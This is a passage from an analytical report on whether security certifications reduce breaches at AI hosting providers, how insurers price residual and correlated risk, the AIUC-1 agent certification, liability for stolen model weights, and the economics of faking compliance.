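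### HITRUST's 0.38%

HITRUST's figure counts breaches inside the certified environment, which may be one product or data centre, while the surveys cover the whole company. One of the four surveys, from the UK government, also covers any "breach or attack", so a company could answer yes after a failed attack.

HITRUST's customers and survey respondents also report breaches under different conditions. HITRUST's customers are contractually required to report a breach, but doing so may put their certificate at risk, while survey respondents don't risk losing a certificate by reporting one. Assessors also ask holders of r2, HITRUST's largest certificate, about breaches after a year, and HITRUST searches public sources for breaches that customers did not report.

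The result depends heavily on which breach rate HITRUST's is compared with. Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* counted only malicious attacks that led a client of the insurance broker to notify an insurer or make a claim, and found a rate of 2.35% a year. HITRUST's rate is about 100 times lower than the surveys' 40% but only about six times lower than 2.35%. A fair comparison, unlike either of these, would pair each certified environment with an uncertified one of similar size, industry and data, then count the same events in both under the same duty to report. HITRUST can't impose that duty on uncertified companies because it has no contract with them.

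HITRUST also checked the 50 largest health-care breaches reported to the US government in 2025 and found that none had happened in a certified environment. If 2% of the environments at risk were certified and certification had no effect, the chance that all 50 breaches would happen elsewhere would still be 0.98⁵⁰, or 36%. If 10% were certified, the chance would be 0.5%, and the finding would be much stronger evidence that certified environments are breached less often.

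PECB's *No ISO 27001 certified companies among largest data breaches 2014-2015* makes the same argument and has the same weakness. A thesis by Pandey compares certified and uncertified organisations across 40 major breaches. The sample includes only breaches, so it can't show how often either group avoids one.

HITRUST's breach figures don't include a separate rate for its AI certificate. HITRUST reports that the certificate's requirements address over 97% of the AI attack techniques it observed in early 2026, according to TechIntelPro's *HITRUST Q1 2026 Report Highlights Surge in AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks* (2026). However, a company could meet a requirement aimed at a technique and still fall victim to it.

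### Insurance claims under Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme that covers five basic safeguards: firewalls, secure settings, control of user accounts, malware protection and prompt updates. At the basic level, a firm assesses itself and a certifier reviews the answers. At the Plus level, an assessor also tests a sample of the firm's systems.

Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024), which the UK government commissioned, cites insurance claims data from 2022. Organisations with the certificate made 80% fewer claims than those with the same policy but no certificate. In *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, a government speech for the scheme's anniversary, the cybersecurity minister put the figure at 92% and said the government could now prove that the scheme works. The comparison behind the 92% figure is less clear.

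This is better evidence than HITRUST's because both groups held the same policy, so a claim meant the same thing in each. The firms may still have differed in other ways. According to The Record, fewer than 1% of the five million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024, so those that did were unusual. Many small firms also get £25,000 of free cover with their certificate, and some told Pye Tait that they already had a larger policy. If the claims data come from the free policy, a firm that claimed on its larger one would look as if it had not been attacked.

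Pye Tait surveyed 606 current and former certificate holders and 516 organisations that had never had a certificate. It did not try to measure breaches, because attacks can be rare and victims are often reluctant to disclose them. On a ten-point scale, current and former holders rated their concern about an attack at 5.8, while the other organisations rated theirs at 3.7. Certificate holders also thought it highly likely that they would have adopted the safeguards without the scheme. Pye Tait warns that they may be overconfident, but if they are right, the certificate mostly identifies firms that were already careful.

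The minister also said that organisations that require the certificate from their suppliers have fewer incidents through those suppliers. Pye Tait asked 315 organisations with this requirement whether they had noticed a reduction. Only 8% had, 35% had not, and 57% found it too difficult to say.

### Do ratings and individual safeguards predict incidents?

Outside-in ratings have stronger statistical support than most certificates. Marsh McLennan matched Bitsight's ratings to 12,000 organisations that had bought cyber insurance through Marsh McLennan, and followed them for almost 16,000 company-years between 2018 and 2021. It used each company's rating at the start of the year, so an attack could not have lowered the rating used to predict it.

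| Bitsight rating | Likelihood of an incident, relative to the top group |
|---|---|
| 750 or more | 1.0 |
| 700 to 750 | 1.1 |
| 650 to 700 | 1.5 |
| 500 to 650 | 3.2 |
| 300 to 500 | 4.8 |

How quickly a company patched its systems predicted incidents better than the overall rating did. An insurer with thousands of clients can use differences of this size, but they are less useful for judging any single company. If the best-rated companies had a 2% chance of an incident each year, the worst-rated would have a 9.6% chance, so about nine in ten of the worst-rated would have no incident that year.

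The comparison has two weaknesses. A rate of 2.35% over 16,000 company-years implies only about 376 incidents, split among five groups. Marsh McLennan also compared companies by rating alone, so size could explain part of the pattern. Large companies have more machines on the internet for a rater to find fault with, and they may attract more attackers.

The broker Marsh McLennan (2023) also studied individual safeguards, and reported that organisations that automatically apply secure settings to their servers and operating systems were nearly six times less likely to have an incident than those that don't. A company that automates this probably does many other things well, so the automation may explain only part of the difference. In the firm's *Incident Response Planning Emerges as a Key Cybersecurity Control* (2025), Scott Stransky, who leads its cyber risk research, said that companies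 also have to manage and fully use the safeguards they install.

### When safer firms look worse

Firms often buy security after an attack, so a simple comparison can make safeguards look harmful. Gandal, Moore and colleagues tried to correct for this in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*. They used a compulsory official survey of Israeli firms, which asked about 20 safeguards and about attacks in the previous 12 months. In the raw data, firms with more safeguards were more likely to have had to deal with an attack.

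The researchers needed something that affected how many safeguards a firm had but was not a response to a recent attack. They chose whether the firm had fully implemented security guidance that the government issued in June 2017, well before the attacks in the survey. Of the 993 firms that knew about the guidance, the 384 that had fully implemented it averaged 15.8 safeguards, and 42% had dealt with an attack. The other 609 averaged 14.7 safeguards, and 49% had dealt with one. A rough estimate of the effect of one extra safeguard is therefore

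(0.42 − 0.49) / (15.8 − 14.7) ≈ −0.064

or about six percentage points fewer firms with an attack. Gandal and colleagues' full model also adjusts for size, industry and use of the internet. For large firms that sell online and use cloud services, they estimate that adopting all six of the most basic safeguards cuts the yearly chance of an incident from 80% to 42%.

The estimate is right only if implementing the guidance affected attacks solely through the number of safeguards. Gandal and colleagues treat full implementation as a sign that a firm is vigilant. A vigilant firm probably also trains its staff better and responds to alarms sooner, which would make the estimate too high. This is still the best evidence here that safeguards prevent incidents, but it relies on firms' own reports of their safeguards and does not show whether a certificate adds anything.

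Studies of US hospitals show why the timing of security investment matters. Gandal and colleagues describe one study in which hospitals that invested more in security had more breaches, and another in which hospitals that invested before any breach were less likely to be breached later.

### ISO 27001

Most research on ISO 27001 doesn't measure breaches. Øyvind Toftegaard, for example, examined how certification relates to the technical security of Norwegian electricity grid operators. According to a summary from NTNU, a Norwegian university, the analysis predicted a significant benefit for small operators, was inconclusive for medium-sized ones and indicated a negative effect for large ones.

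Other researchers have studied share prices, with conflicting results. Malliouris and Simpson's *The stock market impact of information security* (2019) links 76 ISO 27001 certifications to falls in share prices, relative to what market movements would predict, and 145 Cyber Essentials awards to rises. *The effect of information security certification announcements on the market value* reports a rise after 111 ISO 27001 announcements. Investors may be reacting to the cost of the certificate or the contracts it could help win, so neither study shows whether the companies became harder to attack.

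### Who seeks a certificate?

Firms choose whether to get certified. If careful firms choose it more often, certified firms will have a lower breach rate even if certification doesn't improve security. Suppose half of all firms are careful, with a 1% chance of a breach each year, and half are careless, with a 5% chance. Suppose also that 80% of the careful firms and 20% of the careless ones get certified, and that certification doesn't change their chance of a breach. The breach rate is then 1.8% among certified firms (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%) and 4.2% among the rest.

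Selection can also work the other way. A careless firm has little else to reassure customers, so it may want a certificate more than a careful firm does, especially if the certificate is easy to get. Swapping the 80% and 20% in the example reverses the two breach rates.

*Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) found this second pattern among websites. TRUSTe sold a privacy seal that sites displayed to reassure visitors. Edelman judged about half a million popular sites using data from SiteAdvisor, whose software signed up for mailing lists and installed downloads, then checked for spam and spyware. Of 924 sites with the seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of sites without it.

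Edelman used Bayes' rule to show that a seal is good news only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones:

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In Edelman's data, 0.17% of trustworthy sites had the TRUSTe seal, compared with 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who saw the seal should have become more suspicious. The result held after Edelman adjusted for a site's popularity and type. It also held when the comparison included only sites that offered downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail the tests.

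TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' descriptions of themselves and was paid by the sites it certified. It had revoked two certificates in ten years. The share of untrustworthy sites among its members rose from zero in 1998, when it had only a few dozen members, to 3.4% in January 2006. However, Edelman had to assume that sites had not changed their behaviour over that time.

A rival seal, BBBOnLine, required more checks. Only 3 of its 287 sites were untrustworthy, which is too few to support a firm conclusion. The estimate for this seal turned negative when Edelman looked only at sites with downloads or forms, and neither result was statistically significant. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants and later closed the programme to new ones.

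TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every certified site had to make changes first. SiteAdvisor's tests also measured spam and spyware, which TRUSTe's rules barely covered. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But TRUSTe's reply is compatible with Edelman's result, because its checks could have improved every site that applied and still left those sites worse, on average, than sites that never applied.

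Firms that get SOC audits may also be more attractive targets. Schoenfeld, in *Cyber Risk and Voluntary Service Organization Control (SOC) Audits*, found that about 29% of S&P 500 companies get these audits, and that those that manage data for corporate customers are more likely to. Such companies hold more data worth stealing, so they could be attacked more than others even if their audits work well.

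### Three separate questions

A customer choosing between two hosts needs to know whether certified firms are safer, but not whether the certificate or the firms' own habits made them so. A lawmaker considering a mandate needs to know whether certification itself makes firms safer, because a mandate would also cover firms that would not have chosen to be certified.

| Evidence | Are certified or better-rated firms safer? | Did certification make them safer? |
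|---|---|---|
| HITRUST's breach rate | Unknown without a matched group | Unknown |
| Cyber Essentials claims | Probably, for the firms on that policy | Unclear, since holders may have been more careful already |
| Marsh McLennan on Bitsight ratings | Yes, among insured companies | Not tested |
| Gandal and colleagues | Not tested | Not tested, though safeguards probably help |
| Toftegaard on ISO 27001 | Mixed, by size of operator | Unclear |
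| Edelman on TRUSTe | No | Not tested |

None of these studies measured thefts of model weights by states, so they don't show whether certification helps a developer of advanced models prevent them. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* page describes the scheme as protecting against "almost all cyber threats", but Pye Tait notes that it does not address advanced, targeted attacks. Insurance data can also miss these thefts, because spies have every reason to stay hidden, whereas ransomware gangs have to reveal themselves to get paid. A company that never noticed such a theft would count as having had no incident in Marsh McLennan's data.

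### A study of AI hosts

No study that compares breaches at certified and uncertified AI hosts has come to light. One that simply counted breaches would need too many hosts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two yearly breach rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need roughly

*n* = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

host-years in each group. If certification halved a rate of 2.35%, *n* would be about 2,000. SemiAnalysis tracks 323 GPU clouds, so even if all of them took part, the study would last about 12 years.

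Researchers could get an answer sooner by testing hosts directly. They could rent machines under ordinary customer accounts and try to reach a second account they also control. The host would consent beforehand but wouldn't know the date. If 60% of uncertified hosts and 40% of certified ones failed, the researchers would need only about 95 hosts in each group to detect the difference.

Researchers could deal with selection by recruiting hosts that want a certificate and deciding by lottery which ones start now and which wait a year. Many hosts already have a SOC 2 report, so the lottery would work better for a stricter certificate with a fixed scope that includes the GPU cluster. The researchers would test every host's security before the lottery and again a year later, using testers who don't know which group a host is in. They would also have to count hosts that drop out as part of their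 original groups, because the weakest hosts might be the first to leave.

A lottery could show whether certification improves defences against the attacks that the testers try, but not whether a host would stop a state with the resources that the SL5 Standard assumes. If testers with a few weeks and a modest budget broke in, that would prove the host too weak to resist such a state, but their failure to break in would be very little evidence that the host could resist one.

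## How do insurers price the risk that remains?

An insurer that covers an AI host has to set a price even though nobody has shown how much a certificate lowers the chance of a breach. The policy covers residual risk, the losses that remain possible after the host has put its controls in place. The price depends on how often the insurer expects losses, how large it expects them to be, and how unsure it is about both.

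### Building the premium

Suppose an insurer thinks an inference company has a 4% chance each year of a breach that would cost $5 million. Insurers call the chance the frequency, *f*, and the cost the severity, *s*. Across many similar companies, the insurer would pay an average of *fs*, or $200,000, per company per year.

An insurer that charged only $200,000 would have nothing left for staff, brokers' commissions or bad years. It therefore adds a loading, λ, and charges a premium of

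P = *fs*(1 + λ)

With a loading of 40%, the premium is $280,000. If the company is certified and the insurer believes this cuts the frequency by a quarter, to 3%, the premium falls to $210,000.

The saving of $70,000 would pay for a $50,000 audit but not for a $250,000-a-year audit programme. In this formula the premium falls by the same proportion as the frequency, so a discount of a quarter covers the cost of an audit only if the original premium was at least four times that cost, or $1 million for the $250,000 programme. For most providers, the customers that a certificate attracts are probably worth more than the discount.

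Even the $70,000 is optimistic. It includes $50,000 from lower expected claims and $20,000 from a smaller loading. If certification doesn't reduce the insurer's own costs, the insurer may pass on only the $50,000.

The 4% is also uncertain. If the insurer had covered 100 similar companies for a year and four of them had a breach, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 1% to 10%. Expected claims could be anywhere from $50,000 to $500,000 per company, and a cautious insurer will charge more because of that uncertainty. The discount is even harder to justify from claims data. An insurer would need about 5,300 host-years in each group to reliably tell a 3% rate from a 4% rate, according to the sample-size formula for a study of AI hosts. For years to come, any discount for a certificate will therefore depend on an underwriter's judgement.

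According to The Royal Gazette, an executive at Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers, described two ways to price AI liability. An insurer can use past lawsuits to estimate how often losses will occur and how large they will be, or it can connect to customers' AI systems and stress-test them. Lawsuits show what losses cost, but there are few of them and they concern older systems. Stress tests reveal weaknesses in the current system but not what an attack would cost. An insurer of GPU clouds would want both kinds of evidence, and the tests by Nanos and colleagues suggest that stress-test results would be fairly quick to collect.

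### What underwriters ask, and what the policy leaves out

Before quoting, an underwriter usually asks who has administrator access and how they log in, how quickly the applicant installs patches, whether an intruder could reach its backups, and what incidents it has had. If the applicant hosts AI models, the underwriter should also ask how the company separates its customers, who can reach the management controllers, and which cloud and building each service depends on.

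In its *Response to Consultation*, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures AI agents, suggested metrics to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. They include the number of institutions that use the same model, platform or data source, and the time it takes to detect, contain and reverse a mistake. AIUC had banks' AI agents in mind, but an insurer could ask a host for the same figures about its clusters.

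The answers affect the policy's terms as well as its price. Breaches don't all cost $5 million. Suppose the inference company has a 3% chance of a $1 million breach and a 1% chance of a $17 million one. The expected loss is still $200,000 a year. Suppose also that the company pays the first $500,000 of any loss (the deductible) and the insurer pays up to $5 million above that (the limit).

| | Chance | Company pays | Insurer pays |
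|---|---|---|---|
| Small breach, $1 million | 3% | $0.5 million | $0.5 million |
| Large breach, $17 million | 1% | $12 million | $5 million |
| Expected cost per year | | $135,000 | $65,000 |

With the same 40% loading, the premium drops from $280,000 to $91,000, but the company is no safer and now bears about two thirds of the expected loss itself. A certificate that cut the frequency by a quarter would save less than $23,000 in premium, so a lower limit reduces the financial reward for getting certified.

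Deductibles also give insured companies a reason to keep preventing losses, which price can't do. Once a company has cover, it has less reason to spend money on prevention, and the insurer can't watch it every day. But if the company has to pay the first $500,000 of a loss, it still has that much to lose.

Insurers can also refuse to sell cover until the applicant has certain controls. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk" and that insurers can often insist on particular steps. Requiring a control may change an applicant's behaviour more than offering a discount for it, especially when the applicant's customers insist that it carry insurance.

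Exclusions remove whole kinds of loss from a policy. Many cyber policies exclude war, and some exclude certain attacks by states. A developer worried about foreign intelligence agencies should read the exclusions in its host's policy before comparing premiums, because the policy may not cover an attack by one. The insurer and the host may also disagree about who the attacker was, and so about whether an exclusion applies.

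### A false answer on the application

In April 2022 the insurer Travelers sold a cyber policy to International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois. ICS had said on its application that it required multi-factor authentication "for administrative or privileged access", according to Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims*. Its chief executive also had to sign a separate form about the company's use of multi-factor authentication, according to JD Supra's summary of Travelers' complaint.

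ICS had a $1 million policy with Travelers when ransomware hit it in May, apparently its second such attack in two years, according to Reed Smith (2022). Travelers investigated and found that ICS had used multi-factor authentication only for its firewall, not its servers, the law firm Browne Jacobson reports. On 6 July Travelers asked a federal court to rescind the policy, which means treating it as if it had never existed. The insurer said it would not have issued the policy if it had known, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022).

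Seven weeks later, ICS agreed with Travelers that the policy was void "from its inception" and that nobody could claim under it for past, present or future losses (Insurance Journal, 2022). The court entered judgment for Travelers on that basis, according to Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully*, so no judge decided what the question on the form meant. Taft had thought Travelers might struggle to prove its case. The question did not mention servers, and ICS could have argued that managing a firewall is administrative access.

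A GPU cloud could easily give the same kind of answer. Its staff might all use a second factor to log in to the main systems, while several of them share one password for the management controllers. A manager who answered "yes" might believe it, and a clean SOC 2 report might not reveal the gap. It is safer to write down which systems the answer covers and let the insurer ask about the others.

The case also matters to a host's customers. A developer that requires its host to carry cyber insurance may lose that protection because of an answer on the host's application that the developer never saw. The developer could ask for a copy of the application or require a policy that limits the insurer's right to rescind. The insurer could avoid much of the problem by checking the answer before a loss rather than after.

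### When many customers share one host

Insurance works best when losses are independent, because good and bad luck then roughly cancel out. AI hosting often breaks this condition.

Suppose an insurer covers 100 companies, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $5 million. The insurer expects to pay a total of $5 million a year whether the companies suffer separate breaches or all depend on one host whose failure would hit them all. But the amount it pays varies much more from year to year if they share a host.

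| | Companies fail separately | All 100 depend on one host |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims per year | $5 million | $5 million |
| Chance of a year without claims | 37% | 99% |
| Chance of a $500 million year | Practically zero | 1% |
| Money needed to survive 199 years in 200 | $20 million | $500 million |
| Yearly cost of that money, per company | $16,000 | $400,000 |

The last two rows show why shared dependence makes insurance expensive. EU rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year so bad that it is expected only once in 200 years. If investors want an 8% annual return on that capital, each company pays $16,000 towards that return in the first case and $400,000 in the second, plus $50,000 for expected claims. The total price is about seven times as high in the second case, for the same average loss.

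An insurer that overlooks the shared host will also take a long time to discover its mistake. If the chance of a claim is 1% a year, the insurer has a 90% chance of going ten years without one (0.99¹⁰), and meanwhile the business will look very profitable. Competitors may conclude that its price is too high and undercut it.

The insurer can limit the damage by covering at most ten companies on any one host. With ten unrelated hosts, $50 million is enough to survive 199 years in 200, and the yearly cost falls to $40,000 per company. But the insurer has to know who depends on whom, and its customers may not know that themselves. Spreading customers across hosts also doesn't remove every shared dependency. Ten hosts would no longer be unrelated if a flaw in one GPU maker's firmware exposed them all at once, or if they all reused one assessor's mistaken evidence under a scheme such as Appia's.

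*Smart Systems, Blind Spots* (Hill and Pocock, March 2026) is Gallagher Re's main report on the subject, written with MIT and Testudo, a firm that sells AI liability cover. According to The Royal Gazette's *insurers struggling to keep up with spread of AI risks*, the report warns that a serious flaw in one popular model could cause claims from "thousands of unrelated policyholders simultaneously". Unlike a hurricane, which damages one region, an AI failure can spread across industries and borders at once. The report recommends that reinsurers treat AI as a risk to the whole market and cap their total exposure to it, much like the limit of ten companies per host. *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* (Bolivar) adds that existing methods handle this build-up of risk poorly.

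Most of these warnings concern models rather than the machines that run them. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026), for example, describes unmodelled risk concentrated around a few developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Risk is concentrated in the same way when many companies share a host. The best recent example is an outage at a major technology provider in November 2025, which caused losses estimated at $5 billion to $15 billion, according to Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. The estimate may include uninsured losses. It is also a poor guide to losses from theft, because an outage is noticed within minutes and a theft may not be.

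In June 2026 Gallagher Re published a second report, on models that developers release only to a restricted group, and argued that current tests were not designed for underwriting. Ed Pocock, who leads the firm's cyber security work, told Mixides (2026) that insurers care about how models fail, how often, and whether the failures could be correlated. He also thinks that developers who aim for high scores on the same benchmarks may make their models more alike, which would raise the chance that the models fail together. Security certificates give insurers little help in judging correlated risk, because each one covers a single provider. An insurer could hold 100 clean SOC 2 reports without noticing that all 100 companies rent from the same cloud.

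### AIUC-1: a standard linked to insurance

AIUC has gone furthest in linking a certificate to an insurance policy. Its standard, AIUC-1, covers AI agents, systems that use a model to carry out tasks such as answering customers or issuing refunds. AIUC-1 is the best available example of what an insurer might one day require of hosts, although it does not certify them.

AIUC launched the standard in 2025. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 controls in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC first helps the applicant fix any gaps, then tests the agent with attacks modelled on real incidents, and an audit of the evidence follows. Schellman, the first accredited auditor, collects the evidence and writes the report, while AIUC runs the tests and issues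 the certificate. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every quarter.

AIUC's submission to the Financial Stability Board describes how the controls work together for an agent that might issue an unauthorised refund. One control restricts the agent to approved tools, another limits the size or rate of transactions, and a third requires a record of every tool the agent uses. The company can also require human approval for sensitive actions. A tester then tries to make the agent exceed its authority, which is a more direct test than most SOC 2 testing.

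In February 2026 ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, became the first company with an insurance policy based on AIUC-1. The policy covers financial loss from hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and data leaks, and traditional insurers back it, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026). ElevenLabs announced that its agents went through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories, but the announcement doesn't include the insurers' names, the coverage limit or the price.

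An agent that passed all 5,835 tests could still fail often when deployed at scale. If the tests were a random sample of what it would face, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.05% (3/5,835, a standard approximation at 95% confidence). ElevenLabs' platform runs more than three million agents. If each handled one conversation a day, a 0.05% failure rate would mean about 1,500 failures a day. The real figure should be lower, because most callers aren't trying to trick the agent. The tests also measure only how often an agent misbehaves, so the insurer still has to estimate what each failure would cost.

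Larger institutions have since taken up the standard. In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) added AIUC-1 certificates to its STAR registry. In August KPMG (2026) announced a certificate for one of its own AI products after more than 900 tests. In October AICPA partnered with AIUC to offer an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). AIUC had raised $15 million by its launch and $40 million by September 2026 (Neely, 2026, *AIUC $40m*).

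The main criticism of AIUC is that it writes the standard, accredits the auditors, runs the tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser cites Zack Korman's argument that this creates a conflict of interest at every step. The applicant also chooses its auditor and decides what counts as the "agent", a term that Zeltser notes the standard does not define. AIUC helps applicants fix weaknesses before it tests them, so it may end up judging its own advice.

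Kvist has compared AIUC's role with bond rating, saying in The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) that investors wouldn't trust Goldman Sachs to grade its own bonds. Zeltser points out that the comparison can also count against AIUC, because issuers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and this contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

AIUC's founders reply that an insurer has a reason to be strict that a rating agency lacks, because AIUC loses money if certified agents cause losses. The strength of that reason depends on AIUC's share of the losses. Suppose AIUC earns $50,000 by certifying a weak agent, and the weakness adds $200,000 to expected claims. AIUC comes out $30,000 ahead if it bears 10% of those claims, breaks even at 25%, and loses $50,000 at 50%. Traditional insurers back the ElevenLabs policy, so AIUC may bear only a small part of the losses.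 It could publish its share to show whether this is so. The insurers that bear the rest have the stronger interest in strict tests, and they could commission their own.

AIUC's structure also has an advantage, because an insurer that pays claims finds out which certified systems failed and can change the standard. A SOC 2 auditor seldom learns whether a client suffered a breach the following year. According to Why You Should Join, a newsletter that profiles start-ups, AIUC gives safer systems better terms and won't insure riskier ones until their owners have fixed the faults. AIUC can't have had many claims yet, but after a few hundred it would know more about which controls matter than most standards bodies do.

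An AIUC-1 certificate doesn't show that the machines an agent runs on are secure. AIUC advised the Financial Stability Board that a change of hosting should trigger a reassessment of the agent. An owner that moved its agent to a cheaper GPU cloud would therefore need to check whether the earlier findings still held. Insurers of hosting companies could adopt similar quarterly tests of how well each host keeps its customers apart.

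### AI exclusions and AI policies

For years, insurers covered many AI losses by accident. Their policies did not mention AI, so they treated claims involving it like any others. Lawyers call this "silent AI". Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it with the early 2000s, when ordinary property and liability policies covered hacking that insurers had never priced. Insurers responded by excluding cyber losses from those policies and selling separate cover for them.

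The same is now happening with AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard US policy forms and is unrelated to the ISO behind ISO/IEC 27001, introduced an exclusion called CG 40 47. Insurers can add it to general liability policies, which mostly cover injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation. It removes coverage for harm "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines broadly enough to include any trained model that can produce text, images or code.

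That wording could matter to hosts. If a customer's model defamed someone while running on an inference company's servers, that person might sue the company. The company only supplied the computing, but its insurer could argue that the harm arose out of generative AI. A company whose whole business is running such models should check what its policy would still cover with the exclusion in place.

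In Hinton (2026), *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, Erin Kenneally argues that insurers are removing AI from policies faster than they are adding it, and that many companies have lost cover without buying a replacement. Kenneally's company aims to sell underwriters evidence for pricing AI, so it would benefit if insurers worried more about the problem. Gallagher Re's survey gives the argument some support. One in five insurance professionals said a client had suffered an AI-related loss in the past year, and insurance fully covered just over half of those losses, according to Captive.com's *Gallagher Re: AI Liability Emerging as New Risk Category for Insurance Industry*.

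Buyers may not know which policy covers an AI loss. In a September 2026 report, the insurer AXA XL and the consultancy S-RM described four AI losses, including an outage at a critical AI provider, and warned that such losses "may not fall neatly into one category of risk". Hinton (2026) notes in *One AI Failure, Four Policies* that the report did not say which policy would pay for each loss. Chubb's *Insurance Purchasing in the Age of AI* similarly treats AI as changing existing risks, partly by making customers depend more on their suppliers.

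The table shows where a claim involving an AI host would usually start. The wording of each policy decides the outcome.

| Loss | Policy to check first | What may prevent payment |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware stops the host's cluster | The host's cyber policy | A false answer on the application, or a low limit |
| A customer sues over leaked prompts | The host's cyber or professional liability policy | A contract in which the host promised more than the law requires |
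| A host's outage stops a customer's business | The customer's cyber policy, if it covers suppliers' failures | The host is not among the suppliers covered |
| A hosted model defames somebody | General liability | The generative AI exclusion |
| A thief copies a developer's weights | The developer's cyber policy | Cyber policies usually don't pay for the lost value of secrets |

Specialist policies fill some of the gaps. Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo sell separate AI cover, while AXA XL, Hiscox and Beazley have added wording to existing policies to clarify what they include. These products mostly address what a model does, such as giving false answers or discriminating. Hill and Pocock note that AI suppliers' contracts often cap their liability, which leaves the businesses that use the models exposed. A business that relied on a host could likewise have a claim for millions under a contract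 that caps damages at a few months' fees.

### Who would pay if stolen weights hurt other people?

Suppose a criminal group copies a model's weights from a rented cluster, removes the model's safeguards and uses it to attack hospitals, causing $1 billion of damage. The thieves would be liable, but the victims would probably never find them. The hospitals' own insurers would pay first, up to their policy limits, and could then try to recover the money from the host or the developer.

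The hospitals have no contract with either company. Under ordinary negligence law, they would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm by that failure. A certificate might help the host argue that it took reasonable care, while an audit exception it had ignored would help the hospitals. The host could also argue that the thieves caused the damage. No known court decision settles the question for stolen weights.

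Even if the hospitals won, they might collect very little. If the host had $20 million in assets and a $10 million policy, the hospitals could recover at most $30 million, or 3% of their loss. A cap on damages in the rental contract would not bind them, because they never signed it, but the host's bankruptcy would limit their recovery in much the same way.

The limit also affects the premium. An insurer that can pay at most $10 million charges the same whether the theft would cause $1 billion of damage or $10 billion. Insurance therefore gives a host almost no reason to prevent the largest harms to strangers. Insurers may not offer a higher limit. At the event The Royal Gazette covered, the moderator asked whether any balance sheet is big enough to cover some of the possible AI claims.

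Theft of model weights by a state is especially hard to insure. It is rare, so insurers have no loss history, and one theft could harm many policyholders at once. It may also stay hidden for years. Many liability policies cover only claims made during the policy year, so if a theft in 2026 caused harm that led to a claim in 2029, the host would need a policy in force in 2029 to be covered.

Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks. They would also require leading AI companies that sell to governments to have explicit cover for those risks. That cover would help victims up to the policy limit. The requirement would apply to the companies' hosts only if their contracts with the companies included it.

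The victims might not know which host to sue, because several companies' data centres can hold identical copies of a popular model's weights. If four hosts held the model and none had reliable logs, each host's insurer could argue that the thieves took the weights from one of the other three. A developer that releases its decryption key only after remote attestation would at least have a record of which servers received the key and when.

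## When does faking compliance cost more than complying?

A provider that wants a certificate can pay for real security controls or fake evidence of them. The calculation below assumes a provider that would cheat if cheating cost less than complying.

Let *H* be the yearly cost of real controls and an honest audit, and let *V* be what the provider itself saves through having fewer breaches. Let *F* be the cost of faking the evidence, *p* the chance that somebody exposes the fake, and *L* the provider's loss if that happens. Honesty costs *H* − *V*. Faking costs *F* plus an average loss of *pL*. Honesty is therefore cheaper when

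*H* − *V* < *F* + *pL*

which is the same as

*p* > (*H* − *V* − *F*)/*L*

The figures in the worked examples here are invented. Suppose a GPU cloud would spend $150,000 a year on controls and an audit, and would save $50,000 through fewer breaches, so complying would cost a net $100,000. Faking compliance would cost $20,000, plus $2 million in lost customers and legal bills if the company were exposed. The $80,000 difference is 4% of $2 million, so complying costs less on average if the yearly chance of exposure is above 4%.

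Now suppose a host promises to keep out foreign intelligence agencies, which would cost it $100 million a year. *V* is zero, because the weights belong to a customer and nobody may ever notice their theft. Faking compliance would cost $1 million, and exposure would cost $500 million. Faking then costs more than complying only if the chance of exposure is above about 20% ($99 million/$500 million). This threshold is higher than in the first example because the saving from cheating is more than 1,200 times as large, while the loss from exposure is only 250 times as large.

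The formula assumes that an honest provider never suffers the loss *L*. If false accusations gave honest providers a 1% chance of the same loss, the chance of exposure above which faking costs more than complying would rise from 4% to 5% in the first example. Delay also favours the faker. At 10% interest, a $2 million loss five years away is worth about $1.24 million today, which alone raises the threshold from 4% to 6.4%.

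### Small firms and limited liability

A company can't lose more than it is worth, and its owners normally don't have to pay its remaining debts. Suppose the GPU cloud in the first example is worth only $300,000, including its future business. Exposure can then cost it at most $300,000, so the threshold rises from 4% to 27%. If the company is worth less than $80,000, faking costs less than complying even if exposure is certain.

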